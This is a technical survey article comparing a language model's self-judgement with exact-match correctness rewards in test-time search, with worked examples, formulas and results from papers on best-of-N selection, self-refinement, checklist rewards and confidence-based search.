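# A language model's own judgement as the reward in test-time search, compared with exact-match correctness rewards

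## Test-time search and its two kinds of reward

In test-time search, a trained language model uses extra computation on a problem to find a better answer than its first attempt. The model produces several candidate answers, or revises one answer over several rounds, and a score called a reward is used to choose which answer to keep. The reward can come from the model's own judgement of its answers, or from a program that compares each answer with the correct one. The model can judge its answers to almost any problem, though it is often wrong. The program is almost never wrong, but it can only be used when the correct answer is already known.

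A language model can answer the same question in different ways because it chooses its words partly at random. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, each drawn from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token and largely repeats itself from run to run. At any positive value, two runs can diverge early and reach different answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used only this randomness to generate 10,000 independent answers to each problem in four mathematics and programming benchmarks.

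A large set of sampled answers usually includes a correct one. The share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct is called coverage, or pass@N. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, coverage on the mathematics benchmark MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But a user needs a single answer, and the extra samples hardly helped in choosing one. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, and scoring by a separately trained model. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to select a correct answer that was among the samples.

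If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then N independent answers include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the average of this probability over all problems, so it depends on how difficulty varies between them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's measured success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

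### Three forms of search

Best-of-N selection is the simplest form of test-time search. The system samples N answers independently, computes a reward for each, and returns the one with the highest reward.

In resampling until acceptance, the system draws one answer at a time and checks it. It returns the first answer that passes, discarding rejected answers and drawing new ones until the budget runs out. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this method from best-of-N by what each requires of the reward. Best-of-N ranks candidates against each other, so a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount does not change the ranking. Resampling accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, so an overly generous check ends the search early with a wrong answer.

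In iterative search, the reward for one attempt shapes the next attempt or decides whether to stop. A well-known example is Self-Refine, whose loop *ATLAS* (2026) sets out in a version with early stopping:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second call to the model criticises the draft and returns a verdict on its correctness.
3. If the verdict is negative, a further call writes a new draft, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in view.
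4. The loop ends at the first positive verdict or when the budget of rounds is spent.

By default, the original Self-Refine method ran a fixed number of rounds and did not use the verdict to decide when to stop. Other methods adjust the model's internal numerical state between attempts instead of revising the text. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, LatentSeek.

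Hu (2026) points out in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* that a selector can only capture an improvement already in the pool, whereas a revision can create an answer that no earlier sample contained. A revision can also make a correct answer wrong.

### Self-reward and exact-match reward

A self-reward is a score that a model gives its own answer without outside information. The model is given the question, its answer and a request to rate that answer, and in this role it is called a judge. An exact-match reward takes one value if the final answer equals the known correct answer and another value otherwise. Li and colleagues, for instance, use 0 for a match and −1 for anything else. Exact match is one kind of verifiable reward, which is a reward computed by a fixed check. Other kinds use unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected output, or programs that check formal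 proofs.

The most important difference between the two is that exact match requires the correct answer and self-reward does not. In their survey of learned rewards, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give this as a main reason for using a model as the scorer, since rule-based rewards need problems with accessible answers or specifications, while a scoring model can handle new questions.

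A model judge errs far more often than an exact-match reward. The exact-match reward is right about the final answer whenever the answer key is right and the comparison recognises equivalent ways of writing the answer. It ignores the reasoning, but when Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind matching answers to school-level word problems, they found more than 90% of the chains valid. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes model judges' scores as noisy, inconsistent and often poorly calibrated, with a high rate of accepted wrong answers. A search that optimises such a score strongly can finish with worse answers than weaker optimisation would have found, an effect called overoptimisation.

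A reward's density is how much it reveals about failed attempts. Exact match is sparse because all failed attempts get the same score, so an answer with one arithmetic slip scores no better than nonsense. A self-reward can be dense, giving a near miss a higher score than a hopeless attempt. This hardly matters for best-of-N, where the selector only has to tell right answers from wrong ones. A dense score is more useful in iterative search because it can indicate what to try next, although it can also be misleading.

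The last difference is how much computation the rewards need. Comparing two short strings takes almost none, while every self-judgement is another run of the model. Iyengar counts one call to a judge as equal to generating one answer, and counts running tests as zero. The share of computation that goes into judging depends on how long the answers take to write. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured this share in tokens. It was 2.8% for software repair, where the model works through a whole code repository before it proposes a change. It was 98% on MATH problems, where eight short answers took about 7,000 tokens to write and a second small model used about 331,000 tokens to judge them.

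### Measuring what a reward achieves

Two rates describe a judge or check that accepts and rejects answers. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. They can look very different for the same judge. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 20 are correct, and a judge accepts 18 of the correct answers and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 20%, which sounds tolerable. Precision is 18 out of 34, or 53%, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. The harder the problems, the more wrong answers there are to let through, and the lower the precision at a given false-positive rate. (The word has a looser meaning in some papers. Brown and colleagues use "precision" for the general ability to pick correct answers out of a collection.)

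Real judges can be much worse than the invented one. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, the model Qwen3.6-27B judged code changes one at a time. It accepted 94% of the correct changes but rejected only 4% of the wrong ones, and a judge that accepts nearly everything gives a search almost no information about which changes are correct.

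Neither rate shows how much a whole search gains. For that, the natural yardstick is a perfect selector, which would return a correct answer whenever the samples include one and whose accuracy therefore equals coverage. Recovery is the gain from a given reward over the no-search baseline, divided by the gain that a perfect selector would achieve:

recovery = (accuracy with the reward − accuracy of a single attempt) ÷ (coverage − accuracy of a single attempt)

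Suppose a model solves four of ten problems on its first try. When it samples several answers to each problem, eight problems have at least one correct answer, so coverage is 80%. The model then judges its own answers, and the ones it picks are correct on six problems. Self-selection gained two problems where a perfect selector would have gained four, so recovery is 50%. The generation-verification gap is coverage minus the accuracy after selection, which here is 20 percentage points.

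Recovery measures the net change. The six solved problems might be the original four plus two new ones, or three of the original four plus three new ones if the judge discarded a correct answer. If the judge loses more correct answers than it gains, recovery is negative.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues give a real example of this calculation. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. When the same model compared the candidates and picked one, it solved 76.4%, recovering 9.4 of the 12 points that perfect selection would have gained, or 78.3%. The 67.0% baseline comes from a separate single run. The eight attempts were correct 68.4% of the time on average, and using that baseline instead lowers recovery to about 75%. Small differences in recovery between papers therefore mean little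 unless the papers use the same kind of baseline.

### A ceiling in experiments and a check in deployment

Many experiments report a search guided by exact match alongside one guided by self-reward, and the exact-match search nearly always scores much higher. Because it stops as soon as the known answer appears, its score measures coverage, the share of problems for which the search produced a correct answer at some point. The higher score therefore does not show that exact match is a better method. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a program that guesses at random, never repeats a guess and stops when the answer key confirms the letter will always be "right" within four guesses, even though it has no ability to answer the question.

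Earlier papers had reported that models improve when they review and revise their own answers, but had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading this can be by running the procedure with and without the correct answers, for up to two rounds of revision. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the answer key determined when to stop, but fell to 41.8% when the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. On school-level mathematics, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% without it. Huang and colleagues object to using the key because there is little reason to ask a model for an answer we already have.

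Those models are now old, but an answer key still helps newer ones. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their first answer was right or wrong. This raised accuracy over unaided self-reflection for all five, by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from avoiding harmful revisions, as the models kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers.

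The exact-match result is still useful as a ceiling because it separates failures to generate a correct candidate from failures to choose one. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 nano still missed had no correct change among the eight candidates. Even a flawless judge could have added only 2.6 points, so further progress had to come from better candidates.

Other verifiable rewards can guide a search on an unsolved problem, because the check needs only the problem statement. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a proposed proof follows. Stroebl and colleagues class such a checker as an oracle, meaning that it has no false positives, so a system can keep resampling until a proof passes. The theorem must first be written in a formal language, which restricts the method to part of mathematics. Planning puzzles can also be checked without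 a known solution. On Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that a simple plan-checking program and a committee of model judges each raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. The run with the judges used 113.7 million tokens in total, compared with 18.1 million for the run with the checker, so there is no case for self-judgement where a reliable check that takes little compute exists.

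Software lies in between, since unit tests can pass code that is wrong. It also shows that the same kind of check can serve in either role. A programming task may come with a few public tests, which a system is free to run during its search, while the benchmark keeps further tests hidden for the final grading. Selecting with the hidden tests gives a ceiling. Hu compared the options on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with five candidate programs per task:

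| How the program is chosen | Accuracy | Recovery | What the choice requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 72.33% | 0% | Nothing |
| Tests written by a model | 75.03% | 23% | Nothing beyond the task |
| Judgement by a model of the same family | 75.83% | 30% | Nothing beyond the task |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 69% | A task that comes with tests |
| Any candidate that passes the official grading | 84.07% | 100% | The official verdicts |

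With the model judge as the reward, the search solved 199 tasks that the first sample had failed, but failed 98 that the first sample had passed. With the public tests as the reward, it solved 235 tasks that the first sample had failed and lost none. Hu treats the public-test result as an upper bound rather than a result users could count on, partly because only 50 of the 1,055 tasks had been checked for overlap between the public and hidden tests. Any overlap would give the search part of the answer key.

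## How a model's judgement becomes a score

Most ways of obtaining a self-reward involve asking the model about the answer, and the question can take different forms. A search program can also use the probabilities that the model gave to its own words as it wrote them, or the number of samples that reach the same final answer, neither of which requires a further question.

| Form of self-reward | Input to the judging step | Score | Extra model calls for N answers |
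|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Question and one answer | Correct or incorrect | N |
| Probability of "true" | Question and one answer | 0 to 1 | N |
| Share of yes votes | Question and one answer, K times | 0 to 1 | K × N |
| Graded score | Question, one answer and a scale | For example, 1 to 5 | N |
| Checklist of four questions | Question and one answer, four times | For example, −1 to 0 | 4 × N |
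| Comparison | Question and two answers | The better of the two | Up to N(N − 1)/2 |
| Confidence | Token probabilities saved during writing | 0 to 1 | None |
| Agreement | Final answers of all samples | Share of samples | None |

### Verdicts and the probability of "true"

To give a verdict, the model reads the question and one answer, usually writes out a check, and ends with a fixed word that a program can read. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted the model to verify a solution step by step and then write "Yes" or "No". A verdict is enough to decide whether a search should stop, but it is less useful for choosing among candidates because all accepted answers have the same score.

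The program can get a finer number from the same question by reading the probability that the model gave to "Yes" or "true" when it reached the verdict, or by asking K times and taking the share of yes votes. The results can differ when the model writes out a check first. If the check ends with "so the solution is right", "Yes" becomes almost certain, so the probability reflects that one check. Repeated verdicts also capture the variation between checks, but they require K times as much computation.

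Repeating an evaluation cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that averaging K evaluations reduces the variance in proportion to 1/K but leaves the bias unchanged. In the paper's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts at computer tasks, one successful and one failed. The successful attempt got the higher score in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.5% with the average of 16. The paper attributes the small gains from further repetition to errors that recur across evaluations of the harder examples.

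The probability of "true" can also reach its maximum too early. Kwok and colleagues tested a method that uses this probability to track a robot's progress through a task from video. The score often jumped to 1.0 almost at once, so it could not distinguish a robot that was still making progress from one that was about to fail.

### Graded scores

To get a graded score, the model is asked to rate the answer on a scale. Du and colleagues took their five-point scale from earlier work on self-rewarding models. An answer earns points for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clearly written in the style of an AI assistant, and showing expert quality. None of the points explicitly requires the final answer to be correct, so a fluent solution to a mathematics problem could score four or five with a wrong result. The model also tended to give high scores.

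Whole-number scores also produce many ties. To avoid them, Kwok and colleagues use the probability of every grade instead of only the grade that the model prints:

score = sum over all grades of (probability of the grade × value of the grade)

Suppose the model gives one answer a 60% probability of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 3. The score is the average grade weighted by probability, which is 4.5. Another answer, with 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 4, scores 4.9. A program that read only the most probable grade would record a 5 for both. The average keeps more of the model's judgement, although, as Kwok and colleagues point out, it adds no information about the answer. It requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

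### The LatentSeek checklist

A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. LatentSeek (Li and colleagues) uses four, with prompts from *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025). In that earlier method, several judges each approve or reject one aspect of every candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Lifshitz and colleagues report that this can improve a model's results even when the same model does all the judging.

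Each LatentSeek prompt ends in a verdict of true or false:

| Check | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Decide whether the final answer is correct, without analysing the steps | 1 |
| Understanding | Decide whether the solution addresses the problem as stated | 1 |
| Calculations | Extract every calculation, redo it and reject the solution if any result differs | 2 |
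| Completeness | Decide whether the solution ends in a definite answer | 2 |

The prompts for understanding and completeness include worked examples. In one, a solution uses 1.15 where the problem says "1.5 times the original price" and fails the understanding check. Another example is itself wrong. It accepts 120 km/h as the speed of a 60 km/h train after two hours, and rejects the solution only for giving the wrong direction. In the completeness prompt, a solution consisting only of "final answer: 8" passes, although the example includes no problem to compare it with.

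Li and colleagues add up the weighted verdicts and normalise the total to lie between −1 and 0. The simplest rule that fits this description is:

reward = (sum of the weights of the passed checks ÷ 6) − 1

Under this rule, an answer scores 0 if it passes every check and −1 if it fails every check. It scores −0.33 if it fails only the calculation check and −0.17 if it fails only the final-answer check. The final-answer check, which is the closest to a test of correctness, therefore counts half as much as the completeness check.

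The low weight matters because Li and colleagues counted any score above −0.2 as a positive judgement when they measured the reward's reliability. If they used the simple rule, an answer that the model had itself marked wrong would still count as positive as long as it passed the other three checks. With the −0.2 cut-off, the reward agreed with the answer key on 82.7% of the answers that the search produced for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This is an average over five models, which ranged from 77.2% to 89.8%. The highest agreement was for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which solved 91.8% of the problems on its first attempt, so a judge that accepted all those first attempts without reading them would have been right equally often.

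Li and colleagues also varied the weights between models. For some models, they added a reward for following the requested answer format and gave it a weight of 2 or 3, more than that of the final-answer check, so the score partly measures whether the answer has the right form. On the MATH-500 benchmark, they lowered the weight of the calculation check for two models.

Narrow questions seem to help a judge. Kwok and colleagues split the evaluation of computer tasks into three criteria: whether an attempt met the specification, produced the expected output and was free of error messages. Each criterion alone gave the successful attempt the higher score in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs, and their average did so in 78.3%. But more detailed checks don't necessarily add outside evidence. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that, in verification methods generally, the same fine-grained checks can rest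 on a model's opinion or on objective ground truth.

Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) describes a statistical method for combining verdicts without fixed weights. The method estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and gives more reliable judges more influence. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when the judges make the same mistakes, which is likely when all four verdicts come from one model.

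### Comparing two answers

In a comparison, the model reads the question with two answers and indicates which is better. Kwok and colleagues have the model score both in the same prompt. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and convert the difference into a preference:

preference for A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a preference of 0.5, and the largest possible difference gives about 0.73. The program averages each answer's preferences over many pairs and returns the answer with the highest average.

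Models can favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. Kwok and colleagues counter this by arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in each position. The best few candidates then serve as reference points for the rest. With 20 candidates and three reference points, this takes 74 comparisons, compared with 190 for every pair.

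Comparing two answers is better suited to best-of-N than to deciding when to stop a search, because a preference for one answer doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

### Confidence in the final answer

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a program can measure the model's confidence without prompting it again. Du and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. This works only where a program can find a short final answer, which excludes essays and most open-ended tasks.

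Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced this signal and the two it was compared with, prompted judging and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the model finds the whole text. On MATH-500, the model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and each signal was used either to select one or to weight the votes for each final answer. On a second benchmark, RewardMATH, the task was to find the one correct solution among ten written by various other models, so random guessing would score 10%.

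| Signal | MATH-500, best of 16 | MATH-500, weighted vote | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no weights | – | 78.2% | – |
| Final-answer confidence | 72.2% | 79.2% | 27.1% |
| Probability of "Yes" or "No" | 67.4% | 78.8% | 16.6% |
| Five-point score | 64.0% | 78.2% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity | 55.8% | 79.0% | 2.1% |

Confidence was the best signal in each column, but its practical gain was small. Du and colleagues report the model's ordinary accuracy on MATH-500 as 71.2%, one point below best-of-16 with confidence. The settings for that figure may have differed, but the other three signals apparently selected worse answers than the model gives without search. Plain voting did far better than any of them, and weighting the votes by confidence added one point, or five problems out of 500.

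Perplexity did much worse than chance on RewardMATH, so the text most predictable to the model was usually a wrong solution. Du and colleagues suggest that tokens with no bearing on the answer distort the measure. Their result for the five-point score is less informative about prompted judging in general, because that scale gives higher scores for helpfulness, and a prompt about mathematical correctness might have done better.

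Confidence was more useful in stronger models. Across eight models, the correlation between mathematical ability and success with this signal was 0.83. On RewardMATH, the solution with the highest confidence was correct 40.2% of the time with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 38.5% with the 72-billion version. Even with the best of the eight models, that solution was usually wrong.

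The probability a model assigns to its final answer can be a poor measure of correctness, partly because the answer comes after the reasoning. The probability reflects how naturally the answer follows from the text already written, including any mistakes in that text. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* also notes that token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so answers with 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

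### Latent Thought Policy Optimization

Confidence can also guide a search before the model writes any answer. Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, do this with Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO):

1. The program adds a few placeholder tokens to the question. The model represents each one internally as a list of numbers.
2. The program adds random noise to those numbers and runs the model over the question and placeholders, without generating text.
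3. It computes a confidence reward and shifts the numbers in the direction of the noise, by an amount proportional to the reward.
4. After up to 20 rounds, the model writes one answer, starting from the numbers that earned the highest reward.

At each placeholder, the confidence C depends on the k most probable next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (sum of the logarithms of their k probabilities)

The reward is the average of C over all the placeholders. A higher value normally means that one token dominates. With k = 3, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give C = 3.08, while three equal probabilities give 1.10. C is higher in the first case because the two improbable tokens contribute nearly all of the sum. The formula measures certainty only when the top k tokens hold most of the probability. If the model spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, C would be 11.5, even though the prediction would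 be highly uncertain.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTPO reached an average accuracy of 48.7% over five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 42.4%, and the better of two LatentSeek versions reached 45.0%. Adding placeholders without optimising them gave 45.9%, so the search contributed 2.7 points. About three-quarters of that gain came from three additional problems out of 60 from AIME, a US school mathematics competition. Those three had a large effect because each set of 30 AIME problems counted as much in the average as the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. Ye and colleagues had tuned the settings for each benchmark. With the same settings for every benchmark, the average was 46.8%, less than a point above the unoptimised placeholders.

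LTPO also helped a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. When the model could write up to 64,000 tokens, LTPO raised its accuracy on the 60 AIME problems from 75% to 80%, again a gain of three problems.

LTPO's clearest advantage over a checklist is speed. On GSM8K it took 5.7 seconds per problem, compared with 49 to 62 seconds for LatentSeek, which writes and judges a full answer in every round.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that confidence can rise as the reasoning goes wrong. In their example, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer, 2220, had a reward of 4.781, but the search ranked 120 higher, with a reward of 6.375, even though it contains the forbidden digit 1. In their analysis, a small step towards higher confidence improves expected correctness only where the two increase in broadly the same direction. The program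 cannot check this without knowing the correct answer.

### Agreement among samples

Majority voting scores an answer by the share of samples that agree on it. This requires no judging calls, but the final answers must be easy to compare. Programs and essays are harder to compare because two correct ones may have almost no lines in common.

An answer's share of the votes estimates how likely the model is to reach it. Voting therefore works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most samples are wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time, the vote will usually pick the correct answer when the errors are scattered, but usually not when half of all samples make the same error. As samples are added, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, after which more sampling makes no difference.

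With very few samples, there may be no majority answer. Li and colleagues tested both voting and their checklist for choosing one of three samples per problem. On GSM8K with one answer format, the average accuracy of five models was 73.4% for a single attempt, 75.8% with voting and 80.5% with the checklist. On MATH-500 with the same format, voting and the checklist both reached 61.2%, compared with 60.8% for a single attempt.

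### One wrong answer under each signal

Suppose the question is: "A car drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. What is its average speed?" The model writes that the average is (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50 and gives a neatly formatted final answer of 50 km/h. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the lower speed. If the model tends to make this mistake, the scores might look like this:

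| Signal | Invented score for "50 km/h" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Correct | The model's opinion after one check |
| Probability of "true" | 0.97 | Certainty of the verdict after one check |
| Share of yes votes | 9 of 10 | How consistently the model holds that opinion |
| Graded score | 4.7 out of 5 | Quality by the criteria of the scale |
| LatentSeek checklist | 0, the maximum | Whether four checks find a fault |
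| Comparison with a sample that answers 48 | 0.6 in favour of 50 | Preference between two solutions |
| Final-answer confidence | 0.98 | How naturally "50" follows from the text before it |
| LTPO reward | 6.4 | Certainty about the next token, before any answer exists |
| Agreement | 11 of 16 samples | How often the model reaches 50 |
| Exact match | −1, the minimum | Whether the final answer equals 48 |

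Every score except the last depends on what the model has already learned, so one misconception can raise all of those scores. Some of the high scores are correct for what they measure. The calculation check should pass, since (60 + 40) ÷ 2 is 50, and a confidence near 1 for "50" is reasonable after that expression. Even if the final-answer check caught the error, the checklist score would fall only to −0.17 under the simple rule. The comparison may give the judge a better chance of catching it, because the other solution divides the total distance by the total time. With a single answer to assess, the model would have to produce that method itself.

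## What self-judgement recovers in best-of-N selection

When choosing among their own samples, models have recovered anywhere from none to almost 80% of the gain a perfect selector would achieve. Much of this variation comes from how often the model answers correctly and how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Both effects are easiest to calculate for the simplest judge, which only accepts or rejects each answer.

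### A judge that accepts or rejects

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that the judge accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one (its false-positive rate). The share of all samples that the judge accepts is:

q = pt + (1 − p)f

Of the accepted samples, a share pt/q is correct, which is the judge's precision.

All accepted samples have the same score, so best-of-N picks one of them at random. If the judge rejects all N samples, which happens with probability (1 − q)^N, the program has to pick a rejected one, and that is correct with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − q). Adding the two cases gives:

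accuracy = (1 − (1 − q)^N) × pt/q + (1 − q)^N × p(1 − t)/(1 − q)

With exact match as the reward, accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same as coverage.

Suppose 30% of samples are correct (p = 0.3), and the judge accepts 90% of correct samples (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). Of 100 samples, it accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so its precision is 27 out of 48, or 56%. With eight samples, the judge almost never rejects them all, so picking an accepted sample at random gives about 56% accuracy. Exact match would reach 94%. Self-judgement therefore recovers about 40% of the gain that exact match makes over the 30% accuracy of a single sample.

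| Samples | Accuracy with the judge | Accuracy with exact match | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | – |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.0% | 60% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 49% |
| 8 | 56.0% | 94.2% | 40% |
| 16 | 56.2% | 99.7% | 38% |

More samples help this judge only by making it more likely that at least one passes. Once one has passed, further samples add right and wrong answers to the accepted answers in the same proportion as before, so accuracy can't rise above the judge's precision. Exact match has no such limit, so recovery falls as N grows even though the judge is no worse.

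The limit is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after acceptance = odds before × t/f

The likelihood ratio, t/f, is 3 here, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 9:7. Reaching 90% precision on the same problem would require a ratio of 21, so a judge that still accepted 90% of correct answers could accept only about 4% of wrong ones.

### Why pooled precision overstates the limit

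The calculation above is for a single problem. Researchers often compute precision over all the answers to all the problems together, and this makes a judge look more useful than it is. Take the same judge and two problems, one that the model solves 90% of the time and one that it solves 10% of the time, with 100 samples of each:

| Problem | Correct samples | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
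|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 81 | 3 | 96% |
| Hard | 10 | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Both together | 100 | 90 | 30 | 75% |

Best-of-N returns one answer per problem, so the two problems count equally and accuracy can't exceed the average of 96% and 25%, about 61%. The pooled precision is higher, at 75%, because 84 of the 120 accepted answers belong to the easy problem. A single attempt is right 50% of the time on average, so with many samples the judge can recover at most about 21% of the gap between 50% and perfect accuracy. Calculating this share from the pooled precision would give 50%.

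Both examples assume that the judge makes its errors independently and at the same rate on every problem. Real judges don't meet these assumptions, partly because a model tends to accept the same mistakes it tends to make.

### Agreement overall and agreement within one prompt

Correlations can mislead in the same way as pooled precision. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, with four candidate answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random. Meta's Llama models had written all the candidates, so this was not self-reward. The study defined the best answer as the one with the highest reference score, a number between 0 and 1 from an earlier evaluation, rather than by exact match.

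Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. GPT-5's scores often identified the prompts that had received poor answers, but that doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. Its recovery, measured from random choice, was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

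Tied scores were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt had equal scores 67% of the time. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

Landesberg then ran a separate test in which GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated the figures. Even so, GPT-5 could often distinguish answers it had scored equally. When its separate scores had tied but the reference scores had not, it nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

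The benefit of comparisons is less clear with four candidates. On 3,741 prompts with an incomplete set of comparisons, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But when judges compared every answer with every other, they recovered less than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts, though both used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far above its 21.0% in the main test, so recovery in a small test is weak evidence of recovery elsewhere.

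The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the form of the question. On 500 of the prompts, five judges recovered between 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 69.4% (GPT-5.2). Llama-3.3-70B had written three of the four candidates, so it came closest to judging its own work.

In an appendix, Landesberg repeats the analysis on 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers labelled right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem. This gap was smaller than in the main analysis because most of the variation in these labels was between answers to the same problem. Recovery was about 30%, and 31.8% when the judge chose among four answers, so subjective reference scores don't fully explain the weak selection.

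Selection is harder still when the candidates are long and nearly identical. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on the work of research agents, programs that search for information over many steps and write a report. An editing model added one fault to sound work, and the judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best judges did this for 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of faults in the final report. Ties count as failures, so these figures can be below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Accuracy fell further when the original had to score higher than all of four to seven faulty versions, and it fell most for the long records of an agent's steps. Some drop is inevitable, because the judge fails if even one faulty version scores as high as the original. The test is also harder than ordinary best-of-N, where independent samples usually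 differ by more than one small edit.

### Early experiments with hundreds of samples

Brown and colleagues tried voting and a separately trained scorer in their 2024 experiment, and recovery fell as the number of samples grew. Assuming a single attempt was right 27% of the time, which is Iyengar's figure for the same model, the best method recovered 24% with 100 samples and 20% with 10,000. On some problems, no more than 1% of the samples were correct, far too few to win a vote. Extra samples were much more useful when unit tests were used for selection. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Lite, 250 samples raised the share of solved tasks from 15.9% to 56%.

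Self-judgement did better in Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers per question and judge them itself:

1. The model rewrites an answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a verdict.
2. It repeats this up to 50 times per answer, and the average verdict is the score.
3. If the top answers have scores within five percentage points of each other but disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

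| Benchmark | Questions | Single attempt | Majority vote | Self-judgement | Coverage | Recovery by vote | Recovery by self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 49% | 59% |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 30% | 70% |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% | 23% | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 45.0% | 53.6% | 69.3% | 97.9% | 16% | 46% |

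Self-judgement recovered more than voting on all four benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference on AIME is only four questions, but the differences on the two LiveBench sets are 17 and 22 questions.

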